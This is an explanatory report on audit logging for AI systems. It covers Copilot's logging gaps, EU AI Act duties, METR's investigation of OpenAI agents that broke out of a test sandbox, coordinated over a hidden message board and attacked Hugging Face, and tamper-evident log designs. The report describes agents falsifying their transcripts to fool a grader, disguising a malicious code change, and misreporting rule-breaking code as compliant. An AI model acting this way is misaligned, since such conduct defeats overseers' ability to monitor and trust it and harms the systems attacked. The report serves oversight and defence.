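An intermittent fault like this is easy to miss. If an event goes unrecorded one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Twenty independent tests would reveal the fault about 88% of the time. But regular testing would probably not have exposed the earlier Copilot flaw unless a tester happened to phrase a request in a way that triggered it.

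### Why signatures would not have helped

Signing every entry in both logs would not have prevented the gaps. In Copilot Studio there was no entry to sign, and in Microsoft 365 Copilot a signature would have shown only that nobody had altered an entry that already lacked the file name.

Numbering the entries doesn't solve this either. The counter in ONVIF's signed video reveals a deleted group of frames, but an event that the software never records gets no number. If an administrator opens an agent to the public between entries 501 and 502 and the software fails to log it, the numbers stay consecutive and a hash chain stays intact. An outsider who holds a checkpoint of the log has a reliable copy, but that copy is also missing the event. The draft formats for signing AI agents' logs have the same limit.

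Missing footage is easier to detect than missing log entries because cameras record all the time. If a camera signs a group of frames every two seconds, ten minutes without a signed group is suspicious. An audit log gains an entry only when somebody does something, so ten minutes without an entry might just mean that nobody was using the system.

An auditor can find missing entries if different software also records the same events. For example, if a company's file server logs every file it sends to an AI assistant, the auditor can compare that log with the assistant's own.

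| Time | File server's log | Assistant's log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Sent the budget, for Anna | Anna asked a question; used the budget |
| 10:07 | Sent the merger plan, for Anna | Anna asked a question; no file listed |
| 10:15 | Nothing | Anna asked a question; no file listed |

The assistant's last two entries look alike. Only the server's log shows that the 10:07 entry is incomplete and that the 10:15 entry is probably a question that needed no file. A second log exposed SWE-agent's missing replies in the same way.

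Microsoft's customers could not simply have done this with their ordinary file-access records. When Copilot reads a document, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction, not the event it logs when a person opens the file directly. Korman thinks this is right, because the user did not open the file. But it left customers with no ordinary file events to compare with the list of files in the Copilot entry. For a useful comparison, the file server would have had to keep its own record of what it sent to Copilot. Even that record would miss an answer drawn from a copy or search index that Copilot had built earlier.

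Office 365 IT Pros mentions two other sources of information about Copilot conversations, a compliance record in the user's mailbox and an interface that lets administrators retrieve past interactions. The mailbox records listed the files after the fix, but the site did not test whether they also did before it. If all three records get their list of files from the same part of Copilot, the same files would be missing from each, and having three would be much less useful.

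For Copilot Studio, Knowles recommends searching sign-in records and general activity logs, which can identify who was using the product during the affected weeks, though not what they changed. An administrator could also compare the log with the agents' current settings. If an agent is open to anonymous users and the log has no record of that change, either someone built it that way or an entry is missing. This check fails if someone later restored the original setting.

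### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the most prominent law to require logs from AI systems, applies this requirement to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people by their faces. An assistant that summarises documents is not high-risk merely because the documents are confidential, so a repeat of the Copilot flaw might fall outside these rules.

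The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
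| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes, according to the text published by the European Commission: identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lets the provider choose which data to log. The appliedAI Institute advises providers to base that choice on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

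Opinions differ on how much Article 12 covers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy the article when people and AI share the work. It argues that many serious failures arise because nobody was clear about who was responsible for a decision, or because the person meant to oversee the system did not really do so. This reading is plausible but untested, since the duties have not begun.

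The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, which may well use surveillance cameras. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not contain the input from searches that found no match, so if a system fails to recognise a wanted man at a railway station, the log can meet the requirement without his picture.

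Articles 19 and 26, as copied on the website of the law firm activeMind.legal, use nearly the same wording for providers' and deployers' duty to keep logs. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them among the records that financial law already requires. The European Commission's summary page, *Article 26*, adds that deployers must monitor the system and inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents.

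Six months is a short time to keep logs when a gap can last as long as Copilot's, which was fixed a year after Bargury's talk. When Korman published his findings, a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had none from before mid-February 2025. The deleted logs would have included any other records it might have used to reconstruct the missing accesses.

Article 26 requires companies that use AI systems to keep only the logs "under their control". When a company uses a cloud AI service, the vendor's software determines what is recorded. The customer can comply with Article 26 by keeping every entry it receives for years and still have an incomplete log.

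The logging provisions in these three articles do not require logs to be protected against alteration, and they do not mention signatures, hashes or tamper-evident storage. A provider could keep its logs in an ordinary text file that its own staff can edit. Article 15 of the Act sets cybersecurity requirements, and a careful provider might protect its logs to meet them, but the article mainly addresses outsiders who interfere with the system and offers little protection against a provider that rewrites its own records.

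The law relies more on penalties to deter companies from altering their logs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, provides for fines on companies that give the EU's AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. For the systems it supervises directly, the office can also order a company to retain data, take copies of its records, and seal them during an inspection. These powers give a company that expects an inspection a good reason not to tamper with its logs. But fines deter tampering only if someone can detect it, and sealing records doesn't restore any that were deleted before the inspectors arrived.

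### Which duties apply in December 2026

As of December 2026, no company has to comply with the logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or identifying faces. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I.

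If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, the provider may also keep selling new units of the same model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2029 without the logging that a rival tool launched a month later would need. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

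Other parts of the Act are already in force. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and transparency rules since August 2026. New bans on systems that produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Standards for AI logs

The Act says little about what a log should contain, so much will depend on technical standards. A company that follows a European standard that the EU has formally adopted for the Act is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. If such a standard required tamper-evident logs, most providers would probably build them, even though Article 12 does not mention them.

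The main international candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* says that it sets out common capabilities and requirements for recording events in AI systems and a model for organising the information, and that companies are meant to use it with a risk management system. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had just reached its final draft. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, already gives the standard a 2026 date but lists the European version as a final draft.

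A separate European standard is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 the European standards bodies sent their members a draft on logging, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment. Smith regards the two standards as complementary, and both relate to Article 12.

iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a catalogue page for an earlier draft, describes the international standard as addressing security and privacy as well as the usefulness of logs to auditors. "Security" could mean anything from a password on the log store to signed entries that outsiders can check, so a buyer should not assume that a log which follows the standard is tamper-evident. The same page gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. If the standards bodies keep to that date, providers will have less than six months to adapt their systems before the first logging duties begin.

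Companies that deploy AI agents also have voluntary guidance. In a report that followed an international meeting in Singapore in May, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including auditability. They drew on the practices of leading AI developers, and they acknowledge that some of the principles are much easier to put into practice than others.

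## The OpenAI agent transcripts examined after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some of them tried to falsify their own transcripts during the break-in. Investigators then had to rely on those transcripts to work out what had happened.

OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's technical report confirms that between 11 and 13 July the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed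 the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

### What OpenAI gave the investigators

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, with more access each time they returned.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Share of the agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
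| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Not yet known |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could easily miss agents that did something the searchers had not thought of. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and supplied the relevant week's ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the message board. The original plan was a single two-day visit. If the investigators had stopped there, they would have seen under a third of the activity and missed the false entries in the transcripts, which they discovered only on the third visit.

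The copy of the message board contained about 20 million files and folders. The investigators worked directly with the 1.2 million entries that carried the agents' usual marker, most of which were fragments of larger files. Reassembled, these entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. The investigators also examined the remaining entries with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication.

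The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from any redactions noted in the report.

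METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Estimating when things happened

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not recover them with the time and computing power available. Without them, an investigator can't easily tell whether an agent joined the attack before or after reading about it on the board.

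METR estimated the times of entries by looking for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for instance from a website's reply, and assuming that the entries between two such moments were evenly spaced in time. If an agent learned that it was 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 500, the method would put entry 300 at 10:10.

To test this, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the known times tend to cluster and the method works best where there are many of them.

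OpenAI then looked up the exact times of 20 actions. In ten cases the agent had learned the time at that moment, and the investigators' figures were right to within a few seconds. In the other ten the investigators had estimated the time, and they were right to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample from more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the exact times also came from OpenAI. But OpenAI could retrieve these times, which suggests that its systems had recorded more times and that the obstacle was the work of recovering them for every action.

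The time estimates are good enough for a graph of activity by the hour, but less useful for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first. In one case, an agent seemed to have falsified its transcript before the message board existed. METR thinks this finding was an error caused by a wrong time, a transcript in the wrong order or a false detection.

### What was missing

The investigators could compare the transcripts with a second record, the message board, much as Dai and colleagues had used a log outside the harness. If an agent posted a message, the board should contain the message and the agent's transcript should contain the action that posted it. METR picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action behind each one. They found the action for 93 messages, identified only the likely agent for six, and found nothing for one.

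METR concludes that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. With only 100 messages, the share traceable to an action could plausibly range from about 86% to 97%.

Most of the transcripts were incomplete. Sometimes an agent's working environment reset, which also erased the latest part of its transcript. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent whose environment had reset. In its later reasoning, it remarked on messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts ended too soon, and in three cases an agent had apparently posted a message between half an hour and three and a half hours after its transcript stopped.

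At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down, but it does not know what, and it did not examine the ends of those transcripts.

Comparing the two records would not reveal every gap. An agent that read the board but never posted would leave no message to trace, and any message deleted before OpenAI copied the board would be missing from the sample. The agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the same server were in the part METR received. METR found the estimate consistent with what it saw but did not investigate it carefully.

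The investigators saw very little from before 7 July. OpenAI had set the start of the period under investigation at 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to the server. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a new server, and the messages on the old one were no longer available. METR saw one transcript from before the switch, and OpenAI told it that no critical steps were missing from that period. But OpenAI's report describes agents controlling the server from 26 June to 4 July. It also says that OpenAI preserved the old server's storage, so some of the missing evidence may still exist.

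### Whether agents changed the message board

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents had already gained administrator access to the new server on 13 and 19 July, according to the timeline in OpenAI's report. With that access, they could probably have edited or deleted messages.

METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the board significantly, but cannot rule it out. In the transcripts, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed, and the agents had little reason to make such changes. The investigators had no transcripts from 19 July, so they couldn't check what agents did with their access that day. Their explanation of the risk focuses on 19 July, although agents already had administrator credentials on 13 July, a week before OpenAI made the copy. METR is not sure whether the agents used those earlier credentials.

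On 13 July some of the agents began signing their messages. METR lists 19 agents that published a public key, and its figures add up to 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. The signatures could reveal that a message had been changed, but not that one had been deleted. METR mentions no signatures on the transcripts it received from OpenAI.

### False entries in the transcripts

Some agents falsified parts of their own records, though all the cases METR found were small and easy to spot. Based on 96 transcripts, METR estimates that over 7% were affected. It expects the real figure to be somewhat higher, because its automated search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways.

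A search that catches only obvious falsifications will miss the subtle ones and make falsification seem easier to spot than it is. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to find altered records, it caught about half. If METR's search did no better, about 15% of the transcripts would contain false entries. The comparison is loose, because Dai and colleagues deliberately made their alterations hard to notice.

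The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none. They argue that small tests are a long way from falsification that leaves no trace, and that some intermediate cases should have turned up if agents had got that far. They also saw no messages on the board announcing a bigger success, though they did not search for them thoroughly. The argument is reasonable because these agents shared their discoveries freely, but it would be less convincing for agents that kept their methods to themselves.

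At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts. According to their written reasoning, they were trying to deceive an automated grader that they believed would read the transcripts, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. METR found no evidence that they had tampered with the reasoning itself, in which they were often frank about their intentions.

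### An AI model that read about its own kind

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. This OpenAI model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model had powered nearly all the others.

METR reports several errors by its AI analysts. They left a large amount of data out of an early graph and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not say clearly that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the second analyst suggested that the first had made the behaviour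 sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed a lie. They read many messages and parts of transcripts themselves, but the model had usually selected them. Dai and colleagues used a model from another company to check their audit of agent frameworks. METR reports no such check, which would have been especially useful here.

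### Which logs OpenAI meant

In a technical report published on the same day as METR's, OpenAI acknowledged that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their records, but said that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR had found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI meant different records or a different kind of tampering.

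OpenAI does not say which logs it meant. METR distinguishes between log files that the agents could reach and the transcripts it received, which a separate mechanism recorded. Changes to those files did not affect the transcripts. METR found no case up to 13 July of an agent altering an existing transcript entry. The false entries were already false when the system recorded them.

OpenAI may have meant only that no agent had changed a transcript afterwards, which would agree with METR's findings. An October AFP article, published by The Straits Times as *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), similarly described OpenAI as acknowledging that models had tried and failed to erase or modify their logs.

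OpenAI's statement may also be literally true of the graders, because no grader in this test read the transcripts. METR guesses that if OpenAI had used a grader that did, it would have read transcripts like those the investigators received. In that case, the grader would have seen the false entries.

OpenAI researchers told METR that they were running monitoring systems over transcripts from the incident to look for severe deception. OpenAI's report also describes testing an automated reviewer on some of the same runs. If these systems read the transcripts that METR received, they read false entries too. OpenAI might have a separate, more reliable record for its monitors, but its report does not describe one.

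METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the investigation. On 19 August, a week before both reports came out, the investigators sent OpenAI a draft of METR's report that included their findings from the third visit. OpenAI returned comments, so it had an opportunity to explain the difference. A brief search found no later clarification.

### What OpenAI plans to change

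OpenAI's plan of action covers monitoring, model training, incident response and the security of research systems, but does not mention protecting transcripts from alteration. Some of these measures should help indirectly. Stronger isolation would make it harder for an agent to interfere with the software that records it, and OpenAI intends to train its models to be more honest about their actions.

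OpenAI also plans to rely more heavily on automated monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning result. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. A monitor limited to recorded actions would be easier to mislead with false entries, and the plan does not describe how OpenAI would detect such entries.

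### How far the findings can be trusted

Critics argue that nobody outside OpenAI can verify this record. OpenAI decided what to hand over, and the transcripts had gaps, false entries and no times for individual actions. Agents might have altered the message board, and a model that took part in the attack did most of the reading. OpenAI had also restricted access to the main model, so the investigators could not question or re-run it. The critics say METR established what probably happened, but an audit trail should let an outsider prove it. One of their proposals is to have each entry signed by a component that the agents cannot reach.

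The critics also object to the terms of the investigation. OpenAI limited it to seven questions and to events before 14 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The critics add that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. METR says OpenAI was very forthcoming and twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had pointed out.

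The main finding, that hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated to attack Hugging Face, is well supported because records from different systems are consistent. The investigators could match most of the messages on the board to actions in the transcripts. The critics are right that none of these records can be verified on its own.

Hugging Face also had its own evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and in the transcripts the agents lost access at the same time. Even a few hundred false entries would not account for all this evidence.

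Findings that something did not happen are weaker than findings that it did. METR found no agent that warned a human about the attack, and only three to six that considered giving a warning. But up to a tenth of the activity is missing, and it could have included a warning. METR also found no agent that managed to change an existing transcript entry, but a successful change might have removed the evidence of it.

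### Erased traces in the Australian case

METR could at least read what the agents had written about their aims, while an outside firm that examined another series of incidents had only public data.

In June 2026 OpenAI agents broke into an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the portal contained private information but that the agents did not access anyone's medical records. The government learned of the breach almost three months later. OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have notified the government sooner.

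The weekend before the apology, Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, spent 48 hours studying what the agents had left on public websites between March and September. The agents seem to have started with ordinary research into health and other statistics, then turned to other methods when they had trouble getting data. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that some records of this activity had disappeared or were inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the agents had targeted 55 websites and that most of the data they collected was public.

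The Straits Times reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents covered up their tracks deliberately, although the article's headline says that they covered them up. The traces included a temporary mailbox set to delete itself after 48 hours. An agent might choose such a mailbox to hide its messages or because it was quick to open. OpenAI's transcripts of those runs might show why an agent chose it, if the company kept them and the agents wrote down their reasons.

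## Tamper-evident logs for AI agents

Critics of the Hugging Face investigation wanted every transcript entry signed by a component the agents could not access. Cryptographers have designed similar logs since the 1990s, and in 2026 several groups adapted those methods to AI agents.

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database, and the agent deletes real customer records along with the test ones. The transcript has five entries.

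| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Anna asks the agent to delete the test customers |
| 2 | The agent asks the database for a list of them |
| 3 | The database returns 40 names |
| 4 | The agent deletes 4,000 customers |
| 5 | The agent tells Anna that the test customers are gone |

An intruder might later change 4,000 to 40 in entry 4, or delete entries 4 and 5 from the end of the log. The harness might omit entry 4 or record 40 in it from the start. The company could also rewrite the whole log with its own keys, or show one version to its insurer and another to a regulator.

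### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If r_i is entry number i and H is the hash function, then

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i)

where h_0 is a fixed starting value. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions against signed instructions, uses this formula for its log.

In a toy version, the numbers 14, 52, 40, 87 and 31 stand for the five entries. The hash starts at 0, and each step multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. This gives the hashes 14, 94, 22, 53 and 90. If someone changes the fourth entry from 87 to 60, the last two hashes should be 26 and 09, so the stored 53 and 90 no longer match.

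The chain reveals an edit if the intruder leaves hashes that no longer match. But the intruder can recompute those hashes, and then, as with a single hash, a reader can detect the edit only with a trustworthy copy of the old final hash. Deleting entries 4 and 5 is even easier, because the remaining three entries already form a valid chain.

### Keys that the computer erases

Signing each hash would stop an intruder who has no key. But the computer that writes the log needs the key all the time, so someone who breaks into it will probably find the key. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey in 1999, published methods that limit the damage by changing the key after every entry.

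The computer starts with a secret key k_1, and a trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy. For each entry, the computer uses the current key to make a tag, which is a fingerprint that nobody can compute without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

tag_i = F(k_i, h_i), then k_{i+1} = H(k_i)

Suppose someone breaks in just after entry 4. The only key on the computer is k_5, and nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover k_4. If the intruder changes 4,000 to 40, the tag on entry 4 will be wrong, and the trusted party can detect this by deriving k_4 from k_1. The intruder can still use k_5 to write anything in entry 5.

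If the intruder removes entry 4 and logging continues, the gap will be detectable because the next tag comes from k_5 instead of k_4. But if the intruder shuts the computer down after removing the entry, the log ends after entry 3, as it might after a crash.

The method assumes that nobody had tampered with the computer when logging began and that the computer erases its old keys. These assumptions can hold when an intruder breaks in partway through the log, but they fail if a company keeps copies of its old keys or if an agent can reach the recording software from its first step.

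### Hash trees

An auditor who wants to check one entry in a long chain needs the hashes of all the entries after it. A hash tree makes this much shorter. The log's keeper hashes each entry to get L1 to L5, then hashes the results in pairs until only one is left:

L12 = H(L1, L2) and L34 = H(L3, L4)

L1234 = H(L12, L34)

root = H(L1234, L5)

To prove to the regulator that entry 4 is in the log, the company hands over the entry and three hashes: L3, L12 and L5. The regulator hashes entry 4 to get L4, combines it with the three hashes in the right order, and compares the result with the root. The regulator doesn't need to see the other four entries.

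The number of hashes in a proof grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

The company can also use the tree to prove that it has only added entries to the log. Suppose the regulator saved L1234 as the root when the log had four entries. Once there are five, the company supplies L5, and the regulator can confirm that H(L1234, L5) is the new root. If the company had altered entry 4 in the meantime, it could not supply a value that hashes with L1234 to give the new root.

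Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach published efficient proofs of both kinds in 2009, and Certificate Transparency later used them across the internet, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on recording agent runs. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of website certificates that lets a site's owner discover a certificate issued to an impostor.

A tree reduces the work of checking a log but does not by itself make the log's keeper more trustworthy. The company could alter entry 4 and build a new tree in well under a second, and the regulator would notice only because it had kept the old root.

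### Checkpoints and witnesses

A checkpoint is a signed summary of the whole log at one moment, usually the root and the number of entries, held by someone other than the log's keeper. If the regulator holds a checkpoint for all five entries, the company cannot shorten or rewrite the log unnoticed, even if it has every key. Entries added since the last checkpoint do not yet have this protection.

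A single outside copy does not stop the company from keeping two logs. It could give its insurer a checkpoint for the version with 40 deletions and the regulator a checkpoint for the version with 4,000, and each log would match its own checkpoint. If the insurer and the regulator compared checkpoints, they would find two different roots for the same five entries, both signed by the company, which would be hard for it to explain.

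To address this, Certificate Transparency calls for readers to exchange the summaries they receive, but it leaves the details to later work. NovaFabric instead uses witnesses, independent parties who must all sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. An honest witness refuses to sign a second version that conflicts with the first. In a looser system that requires signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting versions would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

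The table applies the four defences to the six events.

| Event | Hash chain alone | Chain with erased keys | Checkpoint held by one outsider | Checkpoint signed by witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes entry 4 later | Only if the intruder leaves the later hashes alone | Yes, if the break-in came after entry 4 | Yes, if the checkpoint came first | Yes, if the checkpoint came first |
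| An intruder cuts off entries 4 and 5 | No | Only if logging continues afterwards | Yes, if the checkpoint covers them | Yes, if the checkpoint covers them |
| The harness never writes entry 4 | No | No | No | No |
| The harness writes 40 in entry 4 from the start | No | No | No | No |
| The company rewrites the log with its own keys | No | No | Yes, if the checkpoint came first | Yes, if the checkpoint came first |
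| The company shows two versions to two auditors | No | No | Only if the auditors compare checkpoints | Yes, unless too many witnesses collude |

None of the four helps when the harness leaves out an entry or falsifies it while writing the log. This happened with Copilot's missing file names and in Dai and colleagues' experiment with aider. Witnesses cannot help either, because they see only a 32-byte hash and cannot check an entry against facts such as how many customers the company used to have.

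### Who should write the log and hold the key

Pirch and colleagues compare an AI agent to a computer's operating system. The model is like an ordinary, untrusted user, and the software that runs the model is like the kernel, the core that controls what users may do. An operating system doesn't let ordinary users edit its security log, and by the same reasoning a model should not be able to edit its own transcript.

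The harness is a poor place to keep the signing key. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the software that decides which files the agent may open runs with the same privileges as the software that processes incoming messages. A malicious message or extension that takes over such a harness could probably reach the signing key as well as the log. It could then sign false entries that pass every check.

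Agents also give unreliable accounts of their own work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes experiments in which coding agents could cheat by writing code that only worked for the tests. In 22% of their reports, the agents described rule-breaking code as compliant. The researchers could tell because they had logged every action and kept the log outside each agent's container, the closed environment in which it ran.

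A separate recorder should be placed where the action takes effect. Otherwise it may accurately record an agent's false account, as happened with some of the Hugging Face transcripts. In the database example, a gateway between the agent and the database would record the actual command to delete 4,000 customers, whatever the agent had written about it. The gateway can also block any command it has not recorded.

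The next decision is who runs the log. *AGTP-LOG* (2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It gives the signing key to the platform that operates the log, so an agent cannot forge its own entries. But if the company running the agent also runs the platform, the company can still forge them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that an operator runs for itself. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent party keep the records, so that regulators, courts and insurers can get them without the operator's cooperation.

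A second auditor does not replace tamper-evident logs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an agent that matches invoices with purchase orders and reports its own mistakes. The company then has a second agent, based on a related model, repeat the matching from the provider's logs. The paper rates this check as no more independent than the first agent's self-report, partly because an operator with access to the host computer can rewrite those logs. An outside firm using another vendor's model and a simple rule-based program should do better, but it also needs evidence the operator cannot alter.

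The gateway should therefore write the entries, and its key should stay in hardware that neither the agent nor the company's ordinary staff can read. People outside the company should hold the checkpoints. A small business would find this excessive for an agent that sorts email, but it is reasonable for an agent that can delete the customer database.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these methods in a working prototype. It intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields:

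- what the model proposed
- which safety rules checked the proposal
- whether a person approved it
- what actually ran
- what changed
- which documents and other information the agent had used
- which versions of the software were running
- which other agent, if any, had asked for the action

For entry 4, an investigator could see whether the model proposed deleting 40 customers and something else changed the number to 4,000, or whether the model proposed 4,000 and Anna approved it.

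The recorder links events in a hash chain and groups them in batches, normally of 100. It builds a hash tree for each batch and combines the tree's root with the previous batch's result, so a missing batch leaves a gap. It then publishes the combined hash as a checkpoint on a public blockchain, a shared record outside the company that no single party can quietly rewrite. The contents of the events stay in the company's encrypted storage.

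The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed the last position because each event stores the hash of the one before it, and nothing followed the last event. Adding the trees raised detection to 100%. Only the version with published checkpoints could detect two conflicting copies of the log.

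These results are less impressive than they look. The tampering evidently didn't change the later hashes, since a forger who recomputed them would have passed the chain check at every position. All 10,000 events were also in finished batches, whereas in ordinary use up to 99 events could be waiting for the next checkpoint. At one event a second, that leaves more than a minute and a half of recent activity exposed.

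Tamper-evident logging adds little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to their plain log, which took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. They report the increase as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the full system's totals. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to sign a checkpoint. Neither delay would noticeably slow an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply.

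Publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Batches of ten would cut the exposed period to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. These prices depend on fees and exchange rates that change constantly. The workload was mostly artificial, with only 38 events from real coding agents.

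Most companies may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for an internal audit if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. Where both sides already trust the same auditor, a public log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. They think a blockchain has the advantage in disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, but they did not test it against the alternatives.

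The blockchain stores only hashes, so if the company loses the log's contents or refuses to hand them over, the checkpoint proves only that a log existed. An operator can also delay publishing a checkpoint until it knows whether it likes the result, unless an outside party is watching for late ones.

The design explicitly does not aim for completeness, and it does not record actions that bypass the gateway. Mandato makes a stronger claim, that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. This can only be true of decisions that pass through Mandato's system, because an agent with another route to the database would leave no record in that system.

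Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attestation as a partial remedy. Hardware in the gateway would sign a statement identifying the software the gateway was running, and an outsider could compare this with a published version. The company could then no longer secretly switch off recording in the gateway, but the statement would not reveal a second connection to the database that the company had forgotten to close. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, also uses attestation to establish where a record came from.

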